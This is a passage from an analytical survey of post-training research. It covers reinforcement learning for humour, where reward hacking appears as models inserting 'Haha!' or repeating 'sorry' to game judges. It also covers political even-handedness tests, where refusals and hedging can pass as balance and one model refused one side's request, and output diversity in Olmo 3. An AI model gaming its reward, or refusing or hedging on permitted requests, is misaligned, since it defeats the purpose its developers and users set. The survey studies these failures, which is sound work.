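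A model could hack this reward by writing "Haha!" without making a joke. The humour score adds 18.4 to the log-probability, to keep it from going negative, and then divides by 18.4, so one "Haha!" adds about 0.35 to the score for its turn. Suppose training samples eight equally dull conversations, and in one of them the model writes "Haha!" in one reply out of ten. That conversation's average humour score is then about 0.035 higher than the others'. GRPO's usual scaling by the group's spread turns this small lead into an advantage of about +2.6 for that conversation and −0.4 for each of the rest. Training then makes everything in that conversation more likely, including the laugh. More conversations contain laughs in the next round, and this continues until nearly every reply has one and the humour score is far higher.

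Larson's first fix removed laughter from the trained model's replies in the copy that the audience model reads, but left the partner's laughter in. The audience model plays the partner, and a speaker who has just laughed is likely to laugh again. A partner's laugh by itself added about 0.10 to the trained model's humour score for the turn that followed, so the model got credit for its partner's good mood. Among the features Larson measured, partner laughter was also the best predictor of which conversations in a training group got higher humour scores. Features of the trained model's own replies explained only 1.2% of the differences.

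The revised scorer therefore removes laughter from both speakers. It reduced the effect of eight common cues, including "lol" and "hahaha", to almost nothing. However, it relies on an incomplete list. Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" still raised the log-probability by 4.4 to 5.6, and "(laughs)" raised it by about 2. The trained model rarely used the three emoji or "xD", so they can't explain its results. Larson found these weaknesses by deliberate testing, and there is no sign that the model learned to exploit them during training, though it might have with longer or heavier training.

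*jokegen2-1t-rl*, a joke-writing add-on for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking, handles the same problem with a rule in the judge's instructions that forbids signalling laughter. Its developer explains that the model would otherwise learn to add something like "lmao" to everything.

### Three training runs

Larson evaluated the trained models with a combined score for each session:

combined score = share of replies on topic × (1 − repetition) × (1 + 0.5 × humour) × format check

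The format check is 1 if no reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks, such as a stage direction. Otherwise it is 0, so a single violation reduces the whole session's score to 0. Training instead used a weighted sum of similar terms.

Each run continued from the model that the previous run had produced. The table shows the change from the original Qwen model.

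| Run | Weight on humour in training | Combined score | Humour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-C | 0.3 | +0.0593 | not a main measure |
| RL-D | 0.6 | +0.0257 | +0.0032 |
| RL-E | 0.6 | +0.0903 | +0.0092 |
| RL-E, retested | – | +0.0951 | +0.0148 |
| RL-E, retested again | – | +0.1092 | +0.0086 |

Doubling the weight on humour in RL-D barely improved humour. When Larson rescored the same conversations with both speakers' laughter removed, the gain fell from 0.0032 to 0.0001. RL-E was the first run to train with the revised scorer, and it also adjusted about four times as many parameters. Larson had set targets for RL-E in advance, at 0.02 for the combined score and 0.015 for humour. RL-E easily beat the combined target but missed the humour target in all three tests, once by only 0.0002.

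Most of the combined gain came from improvements unrelated to humour. In the main test of RL-E, the number of sessions that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. Given the average scores before and after, that accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement, and Larson found a similar split in RL-C. Humour has half weight in the formula, so its rise of 0.0092 contributed only about 0.003 of the 0.0903 gain. The rest must have come mostly from staying on topic and avoiding repetition. The model learned to produce fewer stray characters and stage directions.

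The humour gain corresponds to an increase of roughly 18% in the predicted probability of laughter, and the target to an increase of about 32%. No human raters compared the trained model with the original, so it's unclear whether people would notice either increase. Larson tested only one family of models and one audience model, with 200 training steps per run, so the missed target doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach conversational humour.

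### Training on GPT-4.1's taste

An earlier blog experiment that Larson cites had none of these safeguards. In 2025, its author used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on GPT-4.1's scores for its jokes. When GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, Qwen kept repeating classics. A more detailed rubric that included originality stopped this, but Qwen then produced absurdities, often with a "bonus joke" at the end, which GPT-4.1 scored highly. Finally, the author asked for a single humour score that took originality into account. Scores rose again, and GPT-4.1 favoured jokes about people being scammed by the devil. The best jokes scored 9 out of 10, but the author didn't find them funny.

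Changing the judge's instructions may help, though not reliably. When one reader asked Claude 3.7 about the final joke, it gave the joke 6 out of 10, then lowered the score to 3 when the reader asked for complete honesty. Another reader also asked for complete honesty and still got a 7.

Both experiments failed, but for different reasons. In the blog experiment, GPT-4.1's score was easy to raise, and training raised it by teaching the model to write whatever GPT-4.1 scored highly. In Larson's, the humour score was hard to raise once the laughter cues no longer counted, so training mostly improved the other parts of the reward. The blog experiment's failure is more worrying for a developer, because the scores rose as if training were working and the problem was only visible in the jokes themselves.

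### Rewards learned from human votes

Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, tested a reward model trained on people's votes rather than an AI's opinion. The votes came from the *New Yorker* caption contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon and the public rates them. Lange first trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate highly rated captions, then applied GRPO using the reward model, a mathematical measure of surprise and relevance, or both.

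The reward model picked the better of two captions for the same cartoon about 65% of the time. It had also learned some irrelevant patterns, such as giving lower scores to captions that contained "@", which usually came before a contestant's name.

With small training steps, GRPO hardly changed the model, and more than 70% of its captions were identical to those it wrote before GRPO. With larger steps, the model gave every cartoon the same output. In some runs, this was "sorry" repeated 44 times, which the reward model scored above sensible captions. Lange then added nonsense captions with a score of zero to the reward model's training data. The reward model learned to separate those examples from real captions almost perfectly, but it became worse at comparing human captions and still scored the repeated "sorry" above sensible captions.

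Forty-six people then ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons: a highly rated human caption, one from the SFT model and one from the GRPO model. They put the human caption first 66.4% of the time, the SFT caption 18.9% and the GRPO caption 14.7%. The difference between the two models could be due to chance. The reward model had scored the GRPO model's captions higher than human ones in about 60% of comparisons. Those human captions were a broader sample than the ones people ranked, but that can hardly explain such a large disagreement.

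The GRPO software worked. When Lange rewarded captions only for being at least five characters long, the model learned to write captions of that length. PPO and DPO did no better than GRPO at making captions funnier, which suggests that the reward was the problem.

### What won the SemEval votes

The MWAHAHA contest compared many methods on the same prompts. A system had to write a joke about a news headline, write a joke containing two rarely combined words, or caption a moving image. These constraints made it harder to reuse old jokes. To illustrate this habit, *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 25 jokes made up over 90% of ChatGPT's output. The organisers collected votes from the public and from paid raters.

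Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that 37 teams submitted systems, some of which used reinforcement learning or long chains of prompts. The organisers' entry, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part of the contest. This suggests that most of the added complexity helped little, though the voting was noisy and small improvements may have gone undetected.

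Tikhonov and Ivanov ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish at MWAHAHA without training a model to write. They had Claude and GPT-5 models produce 50 candidates for each prompt, then chose among them with a model that predicts people's votes. Systems share a rank on the MWAHAHA results page when the votes don't show a clear difference between them, so a first place doesn't mean Tikhonov and Ivanov clearly beat Gemini.

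Their selection method uses 17 features of jokes, such as exaggeration and wordplay. A language model compares two jokes on each feature, and a simple statistical model learns from human votes how much weight to give each feature. The table shows how often the method predicted people's choices in three sets of votes. Humor Arena is the website where Tikhonov and Ivanov collected 2,543 comparisons of computer-written jokes.

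| Source of training votes | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |
| None (AI judge asked which joke is better) | 41% | 32% | 37% |

Reddit votes barely predicted anyone else's choices, so a reward model trained on them would mostly learn what works on Reddit. The untrained AI judge did worse than a coin toss on all three sets, so it would also make a bad reward, whether its preferences are the opposite of people's or something else, such as undecided answers, lowered its score.

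Picking the best of many jokes has an advantage over training on the same scores, because every candidate is something the original model would write anyway. If a good model writes 50 candidates, a flawed judge may pick a mediocre joke, but none of the 50 is likely to be 44 repetitions of "sorry". Larson cites earlier work on cartoon captions in which picking the best of several candidates beat RLHF overall.

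### Judging captions and writing them

Much of the research on cartoon captions tests whether a model understands jokes, which is a different skill from writing them. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), models had to match captions to cartoons, predict which captions people preferred and explain the jokes. The paper proposed using such models for feedback in training a caption writer, which is close to what Lange later tried.

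Models' understanding of humour has improved since then. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) gives an accuracy of about 67% for GPT-4 models on an easy version of the task, where one caption had ranked far above the other. Vural and colleagues trained open models of up to 72 billion parameters to find what is odd in a cartoon, work out how a caption makes sense of it, and choose an answer. On the standard ranking test, their largest model correctly picked the caption people preferred in 76.1% of cases, up from 55.6% before this training. People without special experience scored 65.6%.

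The result was much weaker when both captions were decent. Given one caption ranked in the 30s and another in the low 300s, the 72-billion-parameter model picked the higher-ranked one 50.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A professional caption writer scored 40%, so the crowd's ranking of such captions may be largely unpredictable for anyone.

Training a caption writer depends on comparing captions of similar quality, since two captions sampled from one model are usually about equally good. A judge that can only tell a contest winner from a dud is little help in choosing between them. That may explain why a reward model with respectable accuracy was of so little use in training Lange's caption writer. Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a judge with even that level of accuracy. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) reports that a version of Llama 3 trained on ranked captions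 reached only 58% to 60% accuracy, and the researchers used GPT-5 to evaluate captions instead.

A model trained to score captions may score conversation poorly. Larson trained a scorer on *New Yorker* caption ratings and found that it tended to disagree with the audience model about office banter. Larson later compared pairs of replies and, where one seemed better, agreed with the audience model more often than with the scorer. In the other pairs, neither reply was funny.

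### Does data matter more than the algorithm?

Ajayi and Mitra argue that it does. They had two larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, write jokes in six comic personas, among them a cynic, an absurdist and a neurotic. This gave 24 candidates for each of 1,200 prompts, which Llama 3.3 70B ranked by comparing pairs. Ajayi and Mitra trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the ten best jokes for each prompt, then tried to improve it with DPO or with O-GRPO, their variant of GRPO. AI judges rated the resulting models' jokes about 50 news headlines:

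| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1379 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1254 |
| HumorGen, SFT only | 1145 |
| HumorGen, SFT then DPO | 1137 |
| HumorGen, SFT then O-GRPO | 1094 |
| HumorGen, SFT then one comedian's jokes | 733 |
| Original Qwen 7B | 686 |

SFT on the selected jokes produced a large gain, and neither of the other algorithms improved on it. The choice of data mattered a lot, since training on 998 of the comedian's jokes undid nearly all of the gain. Ajayi and Mitra suggest that material for live performance doesn't work well as written jokes. Adding the larger models' reasoning to the training data usually hurt too, because the small model then tended to explain its jokes.

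The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO and O-GRPO, because Llama's preferences had already determined which ten jokes the model imitated during SFT. The DPO pairs came from the same jokes and the same ranking, so they added little new information. O-GRPO doesn't sample new jokes during training, as ordinary GRPO does. It imitates the existing 24 and gives more weight to the higher-ranked ones. The experiment therefore shows that using the same judgements twice doesn't help much, but it didn't test fresh feedback on the trained model's own jokes.

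The ratings also depend on AI judges. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, ranked the models in nearly the same order, but two AI judges can share preferences that people don't have. Ajayi and Mitra's AI judge agreed with the majority of their three human raters on 35 of 60 pairs (58.3%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight, though they describe the result as well above chance. Only five of the pairs compared SFT with DPO.

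Reinforcement learning helped more in Vural and colleagues' experiments, where the task had right answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.7% to 56.7% at matching captions to cartoons with reinforcement learning alone, compared with 47.0% after imitating worked examples of the reasoning. At choosing the funnier caption, it gained only about four points from reinforcement learning alone and nine from the full combination of extra reading, worked examples and reinforcement learning. The algorithm clearly matters when the reward is reliable. HumorGen's carefully chosen examples may have worked better for writing jokes mainly because imitating decent jokes is safer than optimising for the scores of a judge that can't recognise them.

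## Neutrality: a Google experiment and Anthropic's political training

People who disagree about politics often also disagree about which account of a dispute is fair. A developer who wants a neutral model therefore has to define neutrality before collecting ratings. Google's researchers and Anthropic have defined it very differently.

The choice affects many conversations. On the day of the US midterm elections in November 2026, about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives 5.75% for one week before the campaign's final stretch. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of conversations, but they wanted help deciding much more often in low-profile contests such as judicial races.

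Post-training may also add to a model's political lean. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues in which 18 models favoured Biden over Trump, and did so more strongly after instruction tuning and RLHF. In the same study, short conversations with a model lowered stated support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters.

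### Two definitions of neutrality

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors should describe disputes without taking part in them. They should attribute opinions to the people who hold them, state uncontested facts plainly and give each view space in proportion to its support. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) adapted this policy for a language model at Google. They made one large change by putting peer-reviewed studies on an equal footing with widespread moral positions, which an encyclopedia wouldn't do. They hoped to reduce polarisation by helping readers understand people they disagree with.

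Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a different goal, even-handedness, which means treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Checking for it requires comparing two replies, because one reply can't be even-handed on its own.

The same reply can meet one definition and fail the other. One of Google's test questions came from an imaginary user who endorses factory farming and wants arguments in its favour. The original model listed four, including cheap food and efficient use of space, which is one-sided by Google's definition. The trained model gave arguments for and against, and ended by calling the decision complex. The original model's reply is good by Anthropic's definition, as long as an opponent of factory farming who asks for the case against it gets a reply of equal quality.

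Google's definition seems right for someone who wants to learn about a dispute, but it would irritate a student who has to defend one side in a debate tomorrow. Anthropic's definition serves the student better. But a real user sees only one half of the pair and may get a one-sided view of the dispute.

### Google's 300 examples

Four writers produced the training data. They lived in Brazil, France and the US and had four different religious outlooks, though all were between 20 and 40. They wrote questions and answers about 89 American controversies, from abortion to zoos, and criticised each other's drafts. They dropped any draft that the group still hadn't approved after two rounds of revision, so the data probably favours controversies where the four could agree on what was fair.

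The writers spent one to two hours on first drafts of three neutral answers. They spent far less time on biased answers, which they enjoyed writing. They needed both kinds because a reward model has to learn what a bad answer looks like.

Fourteen annotators then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with three to five people scoring each one. One answer complained that 18-year-olds can buy a gun and die for their country but can't drink, and it got 0. Another mentioned a strong movement to lower the drinking age and added that most countries set it at 18. It contained no insults but left out the other side, and it got 2. A short paragraph with arguments from both sides got 4, and a fuller one with the legal background got 4.33. Hoffmann and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if its average score was 3 or more, and 172 of the 300 answers met that threshold.

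### What the training achieved

The starting point was PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The most successful recipe trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters (a few million here), and left the original model unchanged. It had three steps:

1. The model imitated the 132 best answers.
2. A reward model, also with an adapter, learned from all 300 scored answers.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first adapter for 2,000 steps to raise the reward.

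The researchers compared this with imitation alone, with versions that adjusted all of the model's parameters, and with picking the reply that the reward model scored highest out of ten. They tested every method on 1,190 questions, using ten question templates for each of 119 topics. They used Gemini 1.5 to judge whether each reply was neutral, and other AI judges to check for supporting details and oversimplification. The table covers the versions whose prompts also included a short instruction defining neutrality.

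| Method | Neutral: training topics | Neutral: new topics | Supporting details: training topics | Supporting details: new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 80.6% | 79.7% | 36.9% | 30.7% |
| Best of ten | 87.1% | 86.3% | 69.8% | 69.3% |
| SFT, all parameters | 94.9% | 92.3% | 80.0% | 53.7% |
| SFT then RLHF, all parameters | 96.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 62.9% |
| SFT, adapter | 96.9% | 97.7% | 58.3% | 66.0% |
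| SFT then reinforcement learning, adapter | 99.0% | 99.3% | 84.9% | 86.0% |

Across all topics, reinforcement learning raised the share of neutral replies from 97.06% to 99.08%. The first figure is for the adapter that had already learned by imitation, so the comparison leaves out most of the improvement over the original model, which scored about 80% with the instruction and about 40% without it.

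The rise from 97% to 99% means failures fell from 35 to 11 out of 1,190. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 5% of the 300 training answers, so a two-point difference is rather small to rely on. The other gains are more convincing. The share of replies with supporting details rose from 60.25% to 85.21%, and the share free of oversimplification rose from 68.74% to 91.43%.

Reinforcement learning without the imitation step reached only about 84% for neutrality, less than picking the best of ten replies with the same reward model did. This fits the formula for the RLHF optimum, under which feedback can amplify good answers only if the starting model already gives them reasonably often.

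The judge for supporting details looked for facts, statistics and examples but didn't check whether they were true. In one reply about cryptocurrency, the trained model valued the whole market at around $2 trillion "as of 2023", a level it didn't reach that year. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model still invents details, and say that 300 examples are unlikely to fix this. Invented details are a danger in a neutral-sounding model because a precise false figure makes a balanced answer more persuasive.

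### Did the training carry over to new topics?

Thirty of the 119 test topics didn't appear in the training data, and the best model did as well on them as on the rest. The test would probably have revealed a failure to generalize, because when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters by imitation, the share of replies with supporting details dropped from 80% on the training topics to 54% on the new ones. The adapters show no such drop, which is good evidence that they learned a way of answering and not just arguments for the 89 training topics.

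However, the new topics were fairly close to the old ones. The training topics included veganism, genetically modified food and voting by felons, while the new ones included factory farming, genetic engineering and voter ID laws. All were American controversies, and both groups used the same ten templates. The experiment therefore supports the claim for short questions about similar disputes. It doesn't show how the model would handle Indian politics, a long argument with a user or a request for a campaign speech.

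### Anthropic's traits and paired prompts

Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed as part of its wider character training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit a written list of traits. Some of the political traits date from early 2024. One is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". A third is not to push people to challenge their own perspectives.

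These traits can be hard to apply. A good persuasive essay is meant to alter people's views, so whether one violates these traits depends on what counts as "unduly". Anthropic also wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. It reinforces the training with instructions that the model receives before each conversation on Claude.ai.

To measure the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as an essay for Democratic healthcare policy and one for the Republican alternative. Other prompts ask for stories, jokes, opinions or the research behind a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies on three measures:

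- Even-handedness is whether both replies are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is whether a reply acknowledges the other side, for example with a counterargument or a caveat.
- Refusals is how often the model declines the request.

Anthropic checked the grader by having other models grade some of the same replies. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise. AI graders appear more consistent than people, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, because models trained on much the same text may share political biases.

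### Scores from November 2025 to October 2026

Since the first round, Anthropic has published scores for two models that were current in late April, in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The latest figures come from an October post, as reported in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's test on several companies' models.

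| Date | Tester | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%, Claude Opus 4.7 95% |
| May 2026 | Phan and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%, Claude Opus 4.7 90%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82%, Grok 4.3 53% |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, 99% |

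Small differences in the table mean little. In November 2025, Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' standing instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and found that the instructions can change the score appreciably. Opus 4.7 scored 95% when Anthropic tested it and 90% when Phan and colleagues did. Even Grok's fall from 96% to 53% may come partly from differences in set-up. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a test on which two rivals beat its own models, and for releasing the prompts so that others could run it.

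The 99% figure is hard to interpret. The Stochastic Parrot did not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for it on Anthropic's pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as only slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

The site also ran 36 pairs of its own, and two AI judges from outside Anthropic found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. These results are compatible with a true even-handed rate of 82% to 100%. Among the other models it tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version of one email request in seven of ten attempts and the Democratic version in one. Repeating a request this way is a good way to catch a single unfair refusal, which an average over thousands of prompts would hide.

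### When caveats and refusals look like balance

A high score on one of Anthropic's measures can come at the expense of another. If a user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a carbon tax, stopping twice to explain what critics say raises the score for opposing perspectives but weakens the essay. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its replies, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later listed a large rise on this measure among the improvements in Claude Opus 4.8. Phan and colleagues report the measure without treating a higher figure as better, which seems wiser because the right number of caveats depends on the request.

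Refusals raise a similar problem. A model that refuses to write both the left-wing and the right-wing essay treats the two sides equally but helps neither. Refusing both sides is sometimes reasonable. In The Stochastic Parrot's test, both Claude models declined to give one-word answers on either side of the same political question, as many careful people would. But a model could score very well on symmetry by avoiding politics altogether, so helpfulness has to count as well as equal treatment.

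Graders can miss this kind of avoidance. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, so its 66% score depends more on the choice of grader than the other models' scores do.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) takes another approach. It scores each reply separately for five kinds of bias: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. This catches faults that a paired test can miss, such as two equally opinionated replies. But as Phan and colleagues point out, it doesn't compare how helpful a model is to opposite sides.

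In their own example, GPT-5.5 answered a request to criticise Christianity with a long list of harms, from abuse in churches to colonialism. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws and movements. A reader who saw only one of these replies might find it defensible, because the bias is in the difference between them.

### Training for consistency

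Phan and colleagues call this covert political bias, and their paper lists 38 techniques that produce it. For example, "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims" leaves a worse impression than the same two facts in the opposite order. To measure the bias, they paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked models, in five different wordings, to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong.

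One AI judge compares the tone and framing of the two replies, and another scores how helpful each reply is. Phan and colleagues use both because a model can get a good score for tone by hedging everything, or a good score for helpfulness by writing whatever propaganda the user wants.

The second score, called "helpfulness consistency", is just the average helpfulness of all the replies. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get the same score as one that half-helped both. Detecting the difference would require the tone judge or Anthropic's paired test.

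For training, they used Qwen3-14B, an open model, and about 1,000 prompts. Half of the prompts ask how good or bad some political position is, and reward direct, substantive answers. The other half simply ask the model to tell the user about a topic, such as the politician Nancy Pelosi. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one subtly left-wing answer and one subtly right-wing one. A judge places the model's reply on a scale between the two and also scores its helpfulness. As in OpenAI's safe completions, the reward multiplies the two results:

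| Reply | Points for balance | Points for helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two answers, substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted, substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Midway, but sits on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken output | any | 0 | 0 |

A useful answer with a slight slant therefore scores higher than a perfectly balanced answer that says little, which removes much of the incentive to hedge. The training used GRPO and a LoRA adapter. GPT-5.5, which was not used in the training, judged the results.

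| Model | Balanced tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's even-handedness instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 48.6% | 24.4% |

Adding Anthropic's instructions to Opus 4.7 made its tone more balanced but its replies less helpful by almost the same amount. This trade-off was most extreme in Claude 3 Opus, which had a more balanced tone than almost any other model but was by far the least helpful. The trained Qwen model improved on both scores, so at least some of the trade-off was avoidable. It also stayed ahead when three other models judged the replies, although its tone score fell to 45.2% with the strictest judge.

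The small model had an advantage over the much larger models it beat, because Phan and colleagues trained it with prompts and judging criteria close to those of their own test, while the other companies had trained their models for many things at once. Anthropic's prompts provide a fairer comparison because their wording is quite different. On those prompts, training raised the small model's score from 82% to 98%.

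The training also affected choices it hadn't targeted. An earlier type of test infers how many lives in one group a model would trade for lives in another. On this test, the untrained Qwen model weighted white lives about 38 times as heavily as those of other racial groups, on average. Training reduced that factor to about 3, which is a huge improvement but still not reassuring.

Even-handedness is different from having centrist opinions. Phan and colleagues also had models choose between policy proposals, and placed the models on an axis with simulated US politicians, from about −12 for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to about +11 for Ted Cruz. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Opus 4.7 −5.0 and Grok 4.3 +3.0. Grok was nearest the middle but had the worst score on Anthropic's test, so a developer evidently can't infer much from a model's opinions about whether it will help both sides equally.

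### The US government as a customer

US government purchasing rules give companies a practical reason to publish these scores. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" directing federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, though users may still ask for them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put both principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

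The order is closer to Anthropic's definition than to Google's because it lets a model argue for one side when a user asks it to. But it doesn't specify how much difference between two replies would count as bias, or who should choose the pairs.

Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, discussed the November scores in the context of the administration's campaign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already rejected the claim that the company's models were uniquely biased in a statement on its behalf. He cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found an earlier Claude less biased than most competitors' main models. He also cited a Stanford study of how biased users thought various models were. These are further ways to define bias, and a company under political pressure will naturally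 prefer definitions on which it does well.

### Can a model be neutral at all?

Amodei also wrote that no model is fully balanced in every reply, though better training might change that. There is a stronger argument that no amount of training could produce full neutrality, because every test of neutrality depends on political choices.

Someone has to decide which questions are open, which views belong in the answer, and how much space each view should get. Hoffmann and colleagues excluded topics with a scientific consensus and topics that call some people's dignity into question, but people disagree about which topics those are.

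Paired tests depend on similar choices. Phan and colleagues' pairs include systemic racism with rugged individualism, empathy with logic, and the supermarket chain Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. A model that argues less warmly for systemic racism than for individualism loses points for tone, although very few people on either side think systemic racism is good. The midpoint in their training has the same weakness, because it moves if Gemini's left-wing answers are more extreme than its right-wing ones. They found that Gemini almost always followed both instructions, but they relied on another AI model to check this.

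The political centre also differs from country to country. These tests all deal mainly with American disputes, and a reply midway between the two US parties on healthcare or guns would seem well to the right in much of Europe.

The best case for approximating neutrality is that a developer who accepts this argument may still have to release a model that will answer questions about abortion. If the developer doesn't attempt neutrality, the model keeps whatever lean it happened to pick up from its training data and raters, which is no more neutral than a flawed test.

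Neutrality can also be a matter of degree. Even without a perfect definition, people can prefer a model that writes an essay for each party to one that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and notes that almost any model would fail a test that compared enough features of its replies. It chose a level of strictness that models could reach, which seems fair for a working standard as long as readers don't take a score of 99% to mean that only 1% of the bias is left.

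Developers could also let other people make the political choices. For a model's own policy preferences, Phan and colleagues suggest imitating a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates and makes recommendations, instead of aiming for the midpoint on every issue. An assembly would still reflect one country at one time, but its members would have a better claim to decide than a company's employees.

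### When the evidence favours one side

Balance can conflict with truth. Wikipedia's policy warns against making a fringe view look equal to one that nearly all experts hold, and Phan and colleagues list false balance among their 38 techniques of bias. The most disputable part of Google's definition is therefore its equal footing for scientific and moral arguments.

Neutrality is easier to defend on some questions than on others. Research can address whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but whether a given loss of jobs is worth higher pay for everyone else is a question of value, on which a moral argument deserves as much room as a study. A good answer would report the evidence plainly, including its uncertainty, and balance perspectives only on the question of value. Anthropic's guidelines come close to this by requiring accuracy on every topic, and several perspectives where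 there is no empirical or moral consensus.

Google's researchers avoided the hardest cases by leaving out topics with a scientific consensus, so their 172 training examples showed the model how to balance a dispute but not when balance is inappropriate. The model might present two sides of a settled question in the same calm manner, and their test couldn't detect this because it left out the same topics.

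Consistency training has a related difficulty when one of Gemini's two answers casts doubt on a well-established finding. The highest reward then goes to a reply that casts half as much doubt, unless the judge recognises the false balance. Phan and colleagues say that the training affects only what left-wing and right-wing accounts dispute, not consensus positions, and that holds if both answers state the facts correctly.

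Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues which found that training models to be truthful made them lean left, and they take this as a reason to correct for bias afterwards. The facts might conflict more often with right-wing claims than with left-wing ones, or the people who compiled the training data might have chosen facts that do. A correction would improve the model if the lean came from how the facts were chosen, but could make it less accurate if the lean came from the facts themselves. Neither the Google scores nor Phan and colleagues' two main scores include factual accuracy, so they can't show whether a correction has improved the model or made it less accurate.

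The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's 99%. Some of its paired prompts are questions about what research supports a position, and the grader looks for similar strength of evidence in both replies. If the research is stronger on one side, an accurate model should lose points. A near-perfect score could mean that the pairs rarely involve such questions, that the grader accounts for real differences in the evidence, or that the model presents weak evidence as if it were strong. Someone would have to check the replies against the research to find out.

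## Variety of output: where the Olmo 3 models lost it

Output diversity is how much a model's replies to the same prompt differ from one another. Judging it takes more than the two replies needed to judge even-handedness. A user who asks for a single story never sees it, but a teacher whose thirty pupils each ask for a story on the same theme probably would.

Post-training usually makes a model's output less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines when this happens in Olmo 3, an open family of models. Olmo 3's developers published the base model and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each later stage, so the researchers could measure variety before and after every stage.

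### Wording, meaning and logic

Here are three answers to the question of how long to boil an egg:

- Boil it for eight minutes.
- Eight minutes in bubbling water should do.
- Leave the egg in the pan, at a full boil, until eight minutes have passed.

The answers share few phrases but all give the same advice. Changing "eight" to "four" in the first answer would create two replies that contradict each other in almost identical words. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured three kinds of variety separately.

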